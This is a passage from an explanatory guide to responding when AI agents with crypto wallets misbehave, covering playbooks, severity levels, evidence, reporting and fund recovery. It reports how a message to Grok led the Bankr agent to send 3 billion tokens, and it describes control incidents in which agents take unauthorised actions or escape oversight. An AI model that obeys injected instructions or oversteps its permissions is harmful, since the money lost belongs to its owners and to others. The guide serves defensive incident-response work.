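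| Dynamic Permissions | An agent's access to company systems beyond its current task | Permissions that a smart account stores on a blockchain |

All three also leave signed transactions, token approvals and open loans as they were. A validator checks a transaction's signature and balance but cannot detect that the program that signed it has stopped. A contract with an approval can still collect tokens, and a lending protocol can still liquidate a loan while the agent managing it is offline.

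These tools can still help with containment if the company connects them to its wallets. If an agent reaches the custodian's signing service only through the company's network, the AI Kill Switch could cut that route, which would complete steps one and seven together. Dynamic Permissions might do the same by withdrawing the agent's right to use the service. Anyone relying on either tool for this should test it, because the agent may have another route to the service.

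### Bankr, May 2026

Responders need to know which system can move the money. This mattered in two incidents at Bankr, a service that lets people trade crypto by posting instructions on the social network X.

In the first, an attacker obtained 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet on Base that was linked to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The attacker sent a message to Grok, and a second language-model agent, Bankr's Bankrbot, made the transfer. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, whose text is partly AI-generated, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000 in one passage and $155,000 to $180,000 in another. As with Lobstar Wilde's gift, a seller of billions of tokens might have got much less than their market value.

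The weakness was in the permissions, not in the contracts, which had no flaw according to the OECD. Grok answers strangers in public, and Bankrbot treated its replies as instructions from the wallet's owner, so anyone who could influence those replies had some control over the money. Requiring a person to approve new recipients would have protected the wallet whatever Grok wrote.

Bankr could have contained the threat narrowly by refusing transfers from that one wallet or by ignoring instructions from Grok's account. Shutting down Grok would have been a poor response because only xAI could do it, Grok's many other users would have lost the service, and Bankrbot could still have made transfers from the wallet.

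Later that month, Bankr halted its whole platform after attackers had compromised 14 wallets. The halt also stopped customers whose wallets were fine. But if 14 wallets fail within a short time, they probably share a cause, and any other wallet could be next until the company finds it. Suspending just the 14 would protect only the customers who had already been robbed. Bankr could act quickly because every instruction went through its own service. If each customer's agent had held its own key, Bankr would have had no single place to stop them all.

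The halt couldn't recover tokens that had already been transferred or cancel approvals that customers had granted. A halted platform, like a paused lending protocol, also prevents customers from closing a losing trade or repaying a loan, unless they can sign transactions another way.

### A loan with nobody managing it

In this example, an agent manages a loan of 100,000 USDC. The collateral is 55 ETH at $2,500 each, or $137,500. The liquidation threshold is 80%, so the health factor is 137,500 × 0.80 ÷ 100,000 = 1.1. The account also holds 30,000 USDC, which the agent uses to repay part of the debt whenever the price of ETH falls.

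One morning the agent makes a strange payment, and its owner rightly halts the agent. ETH then drops 10% during the day to $2,250, which reduces the collateral to $123,750 and the health factor to 0.99. A liquidator repays $50,000 of the debt and takes $52,500 worth of ETH.

The owner has lost $2,500, and 23.3 ETH have been liquidated at the day's low price. If ETH recovers to $2,500, those coins will be worth $58,333, and the stop will have cost the owner $8,333 compared with keeping the position. The account held enough money throughout to repay $1,000, which would have held the health factor at exactly 1, or $10,000, which would have restored it to 1.1.

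Several containment steps make this outcome more likely when people carry them out mechanically:

- The unconfirmed transaction that the responder replaces may be a repayment.
- Revoking every token approval includes the one that lets the lending protocol collect repayments, so the owner's own attempt to repay will fail until someone grants it again.
- Moving the remaining funds takes the reserve out of the account, possibly to one that needs three signatures.
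- Withdrawing collateral to a safe place lowers the health factor. Taking out just $12,500 at the start would have brought it down to 1.

How long can a loan like this go without a manager? If prices move at random with no trend, the chance that the price touches the liquidation level at some point is about twice the chance that it ends up below that level:

chance of liquidation ≈ 2 × N(−ln h ÷ (volatility × √time in years))

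Here h is the health factor and N is the standard normal distribution, which gives the probability of a value at or below the number in brackets. The doubling accounts for prices that reach the level and then recover, which is too late for a borrower who has already lost the collateral. For a health factor of 1.1:

| Time without a manager | Chance at 70% volatility | Chance at 200% volatility |
|---|---|---|
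| 1 hour | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 4 hours | Almost zero | 2.6% |
| 1 day | 0.9% | 36% |
| 63 hours (a weekend) | 11% | 57% |

These figures are probably too low for a real crash, but they show that the owner can safely halt the agent at once, because even in a crash the owner normally has time to repay within the hour. The danger comes from leaving the loan unattended until Monday.

When a loan is closer to liquidation, the owner should repay first or, with a smart account, repay and revoke the agent's key in a single transaction. At a health factor of 1.01 and 200% volatility, for example, the chance of liquidation within the first ten minutes is about one in four. If a thief controls the agent, the owner may still need to stop it first. The owner has to compare the $2,500 the liquidator would take with what the thief could take in those minutes.

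The owner needs a handover plan before anything goes wrong, and its main number is the repayment that lets the loan survive unattended:

repayment = debt − collateral value × liquidation threshold × (1 − price fall to survive)

To survive a 30% fall, the owner has to repay 100,000 − 137,500 × 0.80 × 0.70 = $23,000, which raises the health factor to about 1.43. The plan should name someone who can make this payment at any hour, and the owner should keep the reserve in an account the agent doesn't control. Aave and several other protocols accept repayments from any address, so this person doesn't need a key to the agent's account.

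Without a reserve, the owner has to repay part of the loan by selling collateral. This takes much more money, because every sale reduces the collateral along with the debt. Reaching the same health factor of 1.43 means selling about $52,300 worth of ETH, but the owner can withdraw only $12,500 before the health factor reaches 1. The usual solution is a flash loan, which lets the owner repay the debt, withdraw the ETH, sell it and return the borrowed money within one transaction, so no liquidator can act halfway through. Slippage of 0.5% on the sale would cost about $260, plus fees, which is still far below the cost of a liquidation.

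An owner can also narrow the agent's powers without removing them all. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can still read company data but no longer change it. For a loan, the equivalent is a session key that can repay debt and add collateral but can't borrow, withdraw or transfer. The key has to be restricted to the owner's own loan, because Aave lets the caller choose whose debt to repay, and a hijacked agent could otherwise spend the reserve on a stranger's debt. It would be wiser to give this key to a simple rule-based program than to the agent that has just failed.

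### Knight Capital, August 2012

A hurried repair can do more damage than a hurried stop. The best-documented example predates AI agents and involves Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker. Knight sent its customers' orders to the exchanges through a rule-based system with no language model. In a 2013 order against the firm, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, reconstructed what went wrong.

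Knight's system divided each customer's order into smaller ones. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. After a change in 2005, Power Peg could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough to complete the customer's order. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that repurposed the flag (a marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

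When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached that server, and Power Peg began to send the same orders over and over. Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the system continued to trade. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. If the eight servers received equal shares of the incoming orders, erroneous orders would then have gone out up to eight times as fast.

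Within about 45 minutes, the system had turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million.

Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software blocked orders that exceeded it. The firm also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. If staff had first cut its connection to the exchanges, the orders would have stopped and they would have had time to find the fault. The equivalent step for an agent is blocking its signing authority.

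Restoring an earlier version is often the right repair, and it would have helped at Moonwell. But Knight's engineers restored the old code without restoring the flag's old meaning, much as Aave's risk agent updated a timestamp without a matching rate. Before restoring a contract or an agent's instructions, responders should check what else changed at the same time and simulate the restored version with those changes while the agent still cannot sign transactions.

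After Knight stopped the system, the firm still held about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Like the owner of the halted loan, it had to close these positions at whatever prices the market offered.

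## What an incident playbook contains

Knight's engineers searched for the fault on a live system partly because the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. A playbook is a written, rehearsed procedure that sets out who does what in a given kind of incident. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for standards, electronic intelligence and civilian cybersecurity, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which companies can use as a model for writing a playbook. The guide calls AI "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term.

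The guide groups ten voluntary practices into five stages, which also work for an agent with a wallet.

| Stage | Practices in the guide | For an agent with a wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; trained responders | Inventory, severity levels, contacts, drills |
| Detect | Monitoring; protection of the monitors | Alerts from software the agent can't change |
| Respond | Evidence; shutdown | Block signing, then copy the logs |
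| Recover | Verified containment before a restart | Replay the incident, then restart with a small cap |
| Report | Affected parties, government, the public | Exchanges, token issuers, customers, regulators |

### Acting before the cause is known

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although they say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. They focus on control incidents, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's rules or escape its oversight. Unauthorised financial transactions are one of their examples. But if an attacker tricks the agent, for instance with instructions hidden in an email, the agencies count its actions as instructed and don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

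This distinction helps a laboratory that wants to know whether its model breaks rules by itself, but not someone who has just seen an agent send 4,800 USDC to an unfamiliar address. Finding the cause could take hours of reading logs while more money leaves the account.

*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a practice scenario from the small consultancy Synergetic Solutions, describes a booking company's support agent that starts changing the records of customers unrelated to the ticket it is handling. The agent may be faulty, a customer may have tricked it, or an outsider may have its key, and the team has to act before it knows which.

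A wallet playbook should start from what people can see, such as a payment that matches no invoice. The first action should be to block signing, whatever the cause. The cause matters later, when the company decides whether to replace a key, tighten a limit or correct a program.

The guide also defines a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an account rejects an agent's attempt to pay $500,000 for a $500 invoice, the company loses nothing but learns that the agent is faulty and may try again with a smaller amount.

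### What other frameworks add

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, includes a playbook template with six parts: a description of the incident, ways to detect it, severity criteria, a containment checklist, recovery procedures, and messages approved in advance. The template would suit a wallet well. Manipulation is a main concern of the framework, and its six sample playbooks deal with attacks such as poisoned training data and false memories planted in an agent, but none covers a wrong payment.

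The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) introduces the concept of an AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS). It rates a system on observability, meaning how well people can see what it is doing and why, and controllability, meaning how narrowly they can contain it. Moonwell was observable but hard to control. Anthias Labs saw the wrong price within minutes, but nobody could correct it for five days. Bankr could stop everything at once, but it apparently couldn't tell which wallets were at risk, so it halted them all. The institute warns that poor observability leads to such excessive shutdowns. It also points out that people may not recognise an AI incident when it happens, and often detect it as an ordinary security incident first. The book is a conceptual framework, so a company that follows it still has to write the actual steps.

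NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. It announced the plan in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), after a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, but has set no deadlines.

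Wallet owners need Part B more. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a NIST scientist's slides for the meeting, lists AI as a victim, a deceiver, and a tool that multiplies an attacker's or a defender's efforts. These categories don't cover an agent that pays the wrong supplier by mistake.

In May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also published joint advice on adopting agents. TinyFish quotes its recommendation to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Blockchain transactions are hard to reverse, so a company has to rely more on containment.

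The main criticism of the October guide is that it neglects victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, of agents taking unauthorised actions. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. National Law Review notes that the guide does tell laboratories to notify the people affected and share timelines with them. But it gives victims no steps to take themselves, such as what borrowers should do if a faulty risk agent exposes them to liquidation.

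The article also objects that the guide's monitoring practice covers the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but omits the credentials a deployed agent uses to act. The author's company sells security services, but the objection is sound. For a wallet, those credentials are the keys and approvals that can move money, so a playbook should begin with a list of them.

### The inventory

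A responder should be able to find everything the agent can do on one page. For the invoice-paying company, which also has an agent managing a loan, the page might contain the following:

| What to list | Example |
|---|---|
| Keys | Payment agent's session key on Ethereum, expires 31 January; the treasurer or lead engineer can revoke it |
| Limits | $5,000 per calendar day, no list of permitted recipients |
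| Token approvals | One exchange contract, up to 1,000 USDC |
| Open positions | Loan of 100,000 USDC against 55 ETH; the finance manager can repay from a separate reserve |
| Queued actions | Rent payment on the first of each month |
| Running copies | Main server, and a standby that starts automatically |
| Model and supplier | Exact version, emergency contact |

Inventories go out of date. In Synergetic Solutions' scenario, company policy made credentials expire every 90 days, but nobody had added the agent's credential to the list, so it kept working. Token approvals and a smart account's permissions are on the blockchain, so a wallet owner can have a program compare them with the inventory every day and report any difference. People still have to check the custodian's permissions and the running copies by hand.

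### Severity in dollars

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend severity scores but leave the scale to future work. With a wallet, the obvious scale is money. It should count what the agent could still lose as well as what it has already lost:

exposure = money lost + the most the agent can still spend + money that approvals or loans put at risk

Suppose the agent sends $500 to the wrong address on Friday evening and the next routine check is on Monday morning. With its $5,000 daily cap, the exposure is the $20,000 calculated earlier for a weekend. If an unfamiliar contract also has an unlimited approval on the account, the exposure is the entire balance. For a company that could bear a loss of $20,000, the levels might be:

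| Level | Lost or still exposed | Also belongs here | Whom to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | Nothing lost, agent suspended | A bad payment that the account rejected | Nobody until the next working day |
| 3 | Up to $1,000 | | Person on call |
| 2 | $1,000 to $20,000 | A second wrong payment of any size | Incident lead too |
| 1 | More than $20,000 | A key that someone may have copied; customers' money; a loan close to liquidation | Senior management too |

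An incident's level can fall quickly. In the Friday example, once someone has suspended the agent and checked the approvals, the exposure drops from $20,000 to the $500 already lost, and the incident moves from level 2 to level 3.

### Who may stop the agent without asking

The person who first notices a wrong payment may be a bookkeeper or a supplier's account manager. The earlier rule for pausing on an alarm applies to them too. If a needless stop costs $100 in staff time and late payments, and the agent could spend another $19,500 before Monday, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is more than about one in 200. Anyone at the company who can see the payments should therefore be able to suspend the agent, and nobody should blame them for a false alarm.

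The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a slower process in its example of how to divide responsibilities. An engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, legal and compliance staff advise, and the communications team is informed. That is sensible for a public chatbot, where a shutdown affects every user. For a wallet, it's better to separate blocking signing from taking the model offline. Anyone may block signing and tell the others afterwards, while the incident commander decides about the model, the public statement and the restart.

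Whoever stops an agent that manages a loan must also call the person who can repay the loan, and the stop button should display that person's phone number.

A 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours uncovered. If two people are on call and each has a 70% chance of answering within ten minutes, the rate assumed earlier for guardians, at least one will answer in that time in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the software should suspend the wallet automatically. It should also do so if someone acknowledges the alert but makes no decision, because OpenAI's runaway research job continued for hours after a reviewer acknowledged the warning. Only an explicit instruction to keep the agent running should cancel the suspension.

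A monitor outage is another reason to stop an agent. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering. If a payment agent's monitor goes offline, the agent can wait for it to return with almost no downside.

### Contacts outside the company

Most outside help has to come from organisations that can hold the money where it goes next. The contact list should include the custodian, the issuer of each token the agent holds, the bridges on the networks it uses, and the larger exchanges where a recipient might sell. Many of these have a separate channel for emergencies or law enforcement, and a message to ordinary customer support may go unanswered for days. The company should find the right channel in advance and ask what proof each organisation needs, since an issuer may refuse to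 freeze tokens without a police report or court order.

SEAL 911 is an emergency service run by the non-profit Security Alliance. People report incidents through a Telegram bot, which passes the reports to volunteer security researchers who can help trace money and find the right contacts. The volunteers can't reverse a transaction or order an exchange to freeze an account. Fraudsters often pose as rescuers, so the playbook should contain the bot's exact name, copied from the Security Alliance's own website before any incident.

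The company also needs to be easy to reach. TechRadar's contributor recommends giving every agent supplier a contact for incident notices and requiring notification in the contract. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop also wanted contracts to cover notification and the supplier's responsibilities.

### Evidence to keep

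The blockchain records each payment but not why the agent made it or what it tried first, so the company has to record those separately.

| Record | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|
| Prompts, and the emails and invoices the agent read | Whether someone planted an instruction |
| Tool calls, including rejected ones | What the agent tried before the payment |
| Memory files and earlier conversations | What it wrongly believed |
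| Model version, settings and surrounding code | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Limits and permissions at the time | Why the account allowed the payment |
| Signed transactions, sent or unsent, and simulation results | What happened, and what somebody could still send |

Memory would have been the most useful record for Lobstar Wilde. Pash traced the error to a fact missing from the agent's files, and he could not have found the cause from the transfer alone.

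The agencies also recommend keeping model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Most wallet owners rent a model over the internet and have no weights to keep. They may not be able to reproduce an incident by rerunning the prompt either, because, as ExecutiveGov notes, AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions. They therefore have to save the outputs as the agent produces them. A rule-based risk agent is easier to investigate because the same software and input data will repeat the error. For code that an AI helped write, investigators need the code's history, its reviews and the conversation with the model.

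Responders should check the agent's own explanation rather than rely on it. A TechRadar contributor would treat it as a claim and compare it with the log of the system that received the request. According to National Law Review, the guide recommends checking key facts with people and with models from a different family than the one involved.

How long to keep logs depends on how late an incident may be discovered or disclosed. A TechRadar contributor gives three examples from 2026. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another breach. Companies typically delete such logs after 90 days, which would have left Australia six days to save its logs and the victims in the Google case no time at all. Keeping logs for a year would have been long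 enough in all three cases.

Prompts and invoices contain private information, so keeping them for a long time creates a privacy risk. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile long retention with their privacy duties before an incident. Companies should also encrypt the archive and keep private keys out of it, because a thief who obtained the keys could empty the account.

### Playbook: the agent has paid the wrong recipient

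This playbook is for two people at the invoice-paying company, whose agent uses a smart account on Ethereum. Anyone who sees a payment that doesn't match its invoice starts timing the response.

| Minute | First responder | Incident lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Run the stop program, which blocks signing, revokes the session key and replaces waiting transactions. Call the incident lead. | |
| 1–3 | Check that the revocation is in a block and that no payment followed it. | Take over decisions and start a timed log. |
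| 3–5 | Copy the transaction's identifier, recipient, amount and time into the prepared message. | Check the inventory for loans. If this agent manages one, call the person who can repay it. |
| 5–10 | Look up the recipient. If it is a supplier, phone and ask for the money back. If it is an exchange or bridge, send the message to its emergency contact. | Look for other wrong payments. If a key may have leaked, move the remaining money to a clean account. |
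| 10–15 | If the recipient is unknown, contact the token's issuer. If there are signs of theft, contact SEAL 911 too. | Set the severity level and call the people it requires. |
| 15–30 | Cancel queued payments. Revoke token approvals, starting with the largest, but keep any that a loan repayment needs. | Copy the evidence, then stop the model and its standby. |
| 30–45 | Watch the recipient's address. If the money moves, alert the next service it reaches. | Tell management and the unpaid supplier. Write down when the company became aware of the incident. |
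| 45–60 | Pay the genuine invoice by hand, after the lead has checked the address. | Record what is known, who is in charge next, and when they will report. |

Responders message the exchange early so that the message arrives before the payment is final. They have about 16 minutes on Ethereum and almost no time on Solana. A responder working alone should normally send the message before revoking approvals, but if money is still leaving through an approval, the responder has to revoke it first.

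The playbook should also contain a few prohibitions:

- Don't ask the agent to get the money back. It has just made one bad payment and may make another while trying to repair it.
- Don't delete the key, which the company may need for replacement transactions.
- Don't pay anyone who offers to recover the money for a fee.
- Don't restart the agent to see whether the fault happens again.

By the end of the next working day, the lead should file a police report if there are signs of theft, set a date for the investigation, and check whether any legal deadline applies.

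### Conditions for a restart

NIST, NSA and CISA make recovery a separate practice. As National Law Review summarises it, an organisation should rebuild the agent from verified versions, repair the weaknesses the agent exploited, and check that the monitors, logs, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk before the agent resumes.

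For a wallet, the replay can run on a copy of the blockchain from just before the bad payment, with the same invoice, memory and account balance. The replay should include two tests.

In one test, the company submits the bad transaction directly to the account. The account's rules are deterministic, so a single rejection shows that the new limit blocks that transaction. Submitting small variations, such as half the amount or a different unknown address, shows whether the limit also blocks similar transactions.

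In the other, the agent processes the invoice again. A language model's output varies, so one success proves little. If an agent makes no errors in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. A hundred error-free replays are consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, at which an agent that pays 20 such invoices a day could make a mistake about every other day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free replays. These are easy to run on a copy of the blockchain, but they test only this invoice and others like it.

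A small cap limits the loss from errors that the replays don't cover. The company might restart with $500 a day instead of $5,000, which would keep the loss over an unattended weekend to $2,000. A week of 100 correct payments is no stronger evidence than 100 replays, so it doesn't by itself justify restoring the old cap. The company should raise the cap only to an amount it could afford to lose if the fault returned.

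A rule-based risk agent usually needs only one replay of each case, but the cases should include extreme ones. Given what happened at Aave, each replay should show the resulting price as well as the settings. If the contract code was faulty, the company should replay the bad transaction against the repaired contract before moving money into it.

### Drills, and what to time

A discussion exercise is the kind of drill that takes the fewest resources. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system. Synergetic Solutions' scenario has two useful ground rules: participants answer with the people, tools and plans they have today, and some of the reports they receive turn out to be wrong. For example, a wallet team could hear at minute four that a payment went to a known supplier,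 and at minute twelve that the address differed from the supplier's by one character.

A company should also run the playbook on a real account that contains a small sum, with the same custodian and signers, because discussion won't reveal whether a signer's device works. A problem with a signer's device helped delay Mezo's emergency pause. At least one drill a year should start outside office hours without warning.

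An observer should time each step separately, because a single total hides where the delay occurred.

| From | To | Target in this playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A person decides, or the software stops the agent | 10 minutes |
| Decision | Signing blocked | 1 minute |
| Decision | Session key revoked on the blockchain | 3 minutes |
| Decision | Prepared message reaches an outside contact | 10 minutes |
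| Decision | Test repayment reaches the loan | 15 minutes |
| Decision | Evidence copied and model stopped | 30 minutes |

The observer should also send a test payment after the team triggers the stop. If the payment goes through, the stop has failed, and the team has only measured how quickly it can press the button. The team should tell outside organisations about a drill beforehand, so that SEAL 911's volunteers don't mistake it for a real emergency.

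### Reporting deadlines

Some firms have to report an incident while they are still investigating it. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report major incidents involving their information systems to their national regulator. It covers crypto-asset service providers, such as licensed exchanges and custodians, and issuers of regulated stablecoins.

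An incident is generally major if it affects critical services, including those that need a licence, and crosses at least two thresholds. The thresholds include costs above €100,000, effects on more than 10% of the service's clients, more than two hours' downtime of a critical service, and an impact in two or more member states. A successful break-in to the firm's systems that may cause data losses can make an incident major without a second threshold.

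Suppose a licensed exchange uses an agent to process withdrawals, and the agent sends €150,000 belonging to German and French customers to the wrong addresses. The exchange becomes aware of this at 10:00 on Tuesday 1 December 2026. By 15:00 it has concluded that the incident is major, because the costs and the two countries cross two thresholds. If it sends each report at the last moment, the timetable is:

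| Report | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Tuesday, 19:00 |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification | Friday 4 December, 19:00 |
| Final report | One month after the intermediate report | 4 January 2027 |

If the exchange doesn't classify the incident until 9:00 on Wednesday, it has one hour left to report, because the 24-hour limit ends at 10:00. A firm that takes more than 24 hours to recognise an incident as major has four hours from then to report it. When a deadline falls on a weekend or public holiday, many firms may report by noon on the next working day, but banks, trading venues and some other important firms can't use this extension for the first two reports. The exchange must also inform customers without undue delay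 if the incident affects their financial interests.

Reporting under DORA doesn't depend on whether an attacker manipulated the agent, so the distinction in the American guide is no reason to delay a report. The incident must still compromise the security of the firm's systems, and lawyers could disagree about whether an accidental decimal error does. The exchange should decide its position on this before an incident occurs. Halting withdrawals for more than two hours to contain the loss may itself count as downtime, so the exchange should have the report form ready, but it shouldn't delay the halt to avoid having to report.

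Many people and organisations in this field have no reporting duty under DORA. It doesn't cover a manufacturer whose agent pays suppliers, a private person with an agent wallet, or a firm that operates entirely outside the EU. It also generally doesn't cover a developer who only publishes wallet software, or a fully decentralised lending protocol with no company providing the service. Data-protection law, an insurance policy or a customer contract may still require them to report.

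In the United States, the October guide advises organisations to meet their existing legal duties and then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but the bill would not cover an ordinary crypto firm. Borrowers who lose collateral on a decentralised protocol may therefore have to learn what happened from its public forum, as Aave's borrowers did.

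## Recovering funds and deciding who pays

Aave's borrowers learned from the same forum that they could expect a refund. The companies that work for Aave had recovered part of the money from the trading that followed the error, and they asked Aave's treasury for the rest. An owner whose agent has paid the wrong address usually has no treasury to ask and must first try to recover the money from the recipient.

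### Asking the recipient

Asking for the money back works best when the owner knows who the recipient is and the recipient has something to lose by keeping it. A supplier who is paid twice will normally return the extra payment to keep the customer. In many legal systems, people who receive money by mistake have to give it back, although someone who has already spent it in good faith may have a defence. If the owner knows only the recipient's blockchain address, they can send it a tiny transaction with a text message attached. The message should identify the mistaken payment and give a return address. The owner should publish the same return address on their website, because otherwise the recipient can't tell the message from a fraud.

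Even a recipient who has broken no rule may return funds. A follow-up post to TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026), the refund proposal from a company that helps manage Aave's treasury, reported that BGD Labs had negotiated with one of the traders who profited from the liquidations. That trader returned 41.62 WETH, worth about $86,000 on the day of the error.

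Owners often offer a reward for returning the money, but this works mainly on people who expect a freeze or an arrest. Suppose a stranger holds 100,000 USDC that an agent sent by mistake, and the owner offers 10%. A stranger who isn't worried about punishment will find the $10,000 attractive only if they think their chance of keeping the whole sum is below 10%. The owner also can't promise that prosecutors will drop a case, and paying a reward to a group under sanctions may be illegal.

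The reward for returning tokens should depend on what they would sell for. SolanaFloor valued Lobstar Wilde's gift at $441,000. Ten percent of that is $44,100, slightly more than Treasure David reportedly got by selling all the tokens. He might have accepted that reward, but Pash would have paid $44,100 for tokens that he probably couldn't have sold for more than $40,000 either.

### Freezes and courts

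Circle can block an address from moving USDC, but ETH and SOL have no issuer that can do the same. A thief can swap stablecoins for ETH in one transaction, so a freeze is most useful when the recipient hasn't noticed the payment or doesn't know anyone is looking for it. A freeze doesn't return the money to its owner, who still needs either the recipient's cooperation or both a court order and an issuer that can replace the frozen tokens.

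Going to court makes sense only if there is a person or company the court can give an order to and the loss is large enough to justify the cost. A claim that costs $20,000 in legal fees and has a 30% chance of recovering everything is worth bringing only for losses above about $67,000.

Recovering funds can also take a long time. In the Kelp DAO case, Arbitrum's council froze part of the stolen ETH, and a New York court allowed token holders to vote on moving it toward the victims. *Aave Liquidates Kelp Hacker Positions* estimated that the binding vote would take about 49 more days, including mandatory waiting periods. In the meantime, a coalition of crypto projects called DeFi United promised ETH to make up the shortfall. According to *[Direct-to-AIP] WETH Unfreeze and LTV Restoration Across Aave V3 Instances*, the coalition's contribution was to cover about 5,211 rsETH that the attacker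 had sold and nobody could recover.

### A refund from the block builder

The largest sum that Aave recovered came from a mechanism that nobody had designed as compensation. On Ethereum, specialised firms called block builders assemble most blocks, and traders pay them for a good position. LlamaRisk and the documentation of BuilderNet, a network of such builders, suggest that the refund worked as follows:

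1. A computer run for the oracle provider Chainlink sent the risk agent's faulty update to the network.
2. A trader saw it waiting and submitted a bundle, which is a set of transactions that must run in a fixed order. The update came first and the trader's liquidation second.
3. The trader offered the builder a payment for including the bundle.
4. The builder passed 90% of the bundle's value to the address that had sent the update, which received about 141 ETH.

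Under BuilderNet's published rules (2025), a refund goes to the sender of the first transaction in the bundle unless the trader names someone else. The money therefore went to the address that had triggered the liquidations. Chainlink Labs agreed to give the money to Aave.

Accounts differ on who paid the refund. *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs' report, attributes a refund of 141.5 ETH to BuilderNet, while TokenLogic attributes one of 141.60 ETH to another builder, Titan. It is also unclear how reliable such refunds are. BuilderNet's *Refunds* offers them to people who submit transactions privately, but LlamaRisk found that this update was in the public mempool. If 141.6 ETH was 90% of the value, the total was about 157 ETH, less than a third of the 499 ETH that liquidators made.

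A protocol could send every settings update to builders privately and direct any refund to an account reserved for borrowers. Otherwise, the operator of a risk agent could receive money for sending a faulty update.

### Aave's settlement

TokenLogic proposed on 11 March 2026, the day after the error, that Aave refund 512.19 ETH, at a net cost to the treasury of 357.56 ETH. Its breakdown adds a goodwill allowance of 1 ETH and gives these components:

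| | ETH |
|---|---|
| Collateral that liquidators got too cheaply | 382.76 |
| Liquidation bonuses | 129.72 |
| Goodwill allowance | 1.00 |
| **Loss to refund** | **513.48** |
| Refund from the block builder | −141.60 |
| Aave's own share of the liquidation bonuses | −13.32 |
| Returned later by one trader | −41.62 |
| **Left for the treasury** | **316.94** |

The proposal lists a total of 513.19 ETH, but its components add up to 0.29 ETH (about $600) more. The net cost does match the components.

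Chaos Labs had promised that the treasury would pay no more than 345 ETH. Its figure of 499 ETH for the liquidators' gains appears to exclude the 13 ETH that Aave itself had collected. Subtracting those 13 ETH again as a recovery gives roughly 345 ETH, so the promised limit was probably about 13 ETH too low. The trader's later payment brought the treasury's cost below that limit anyway.

By 17 March the refund had reached a binding vote. *Ignas Delegate Platform* (Ignas, 2026), a log by someone who votes on behalf of other token holders, records a vote in favour, on the grounds that the protocol was clearly at fault. The log doesn't give the overall result, so the 316.94 ETH (about $654,000) is the last announced cost and may not have been paid.

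Aave chose to pay in WETH, which suited borrowers whose collateral and debt were both forms of ETH. A refund in dollars would have bought them less ETH if the price had risen before the money arrived. But the refund doesn't restore anyone's loan, and the goodwill allowance comes to only about $60 per account.

### Should the treasury pay for an operator's mistake?

Nobody who replied to TokenLogic's proposal wanted the borrowers to bear the loss. But one person warned that Aave's token holders were becoming "Papa DAO" (a DAO is an organisation run by token holders' votes). They argued that if the treasury pays for every mistake by a highly paid contractor, contractors have no financial incentive to test their work properly. They wanted Aave to pay borrowers immediately and then recover the same amount from the contractor, directly or by deducting it from future fees. They also wanted Aave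 to explain, before any vote, who had approved the settings and why the simulations had missed the error.

By the earlier calculation, spending $200 to review each update is worthwhile if more than about one in 4,600 is faulty, but only for someone who also bears the $1.03 million loss. If the treasury bears the whole loss, the contractor saves $200 by skipping each review, however common faults are.

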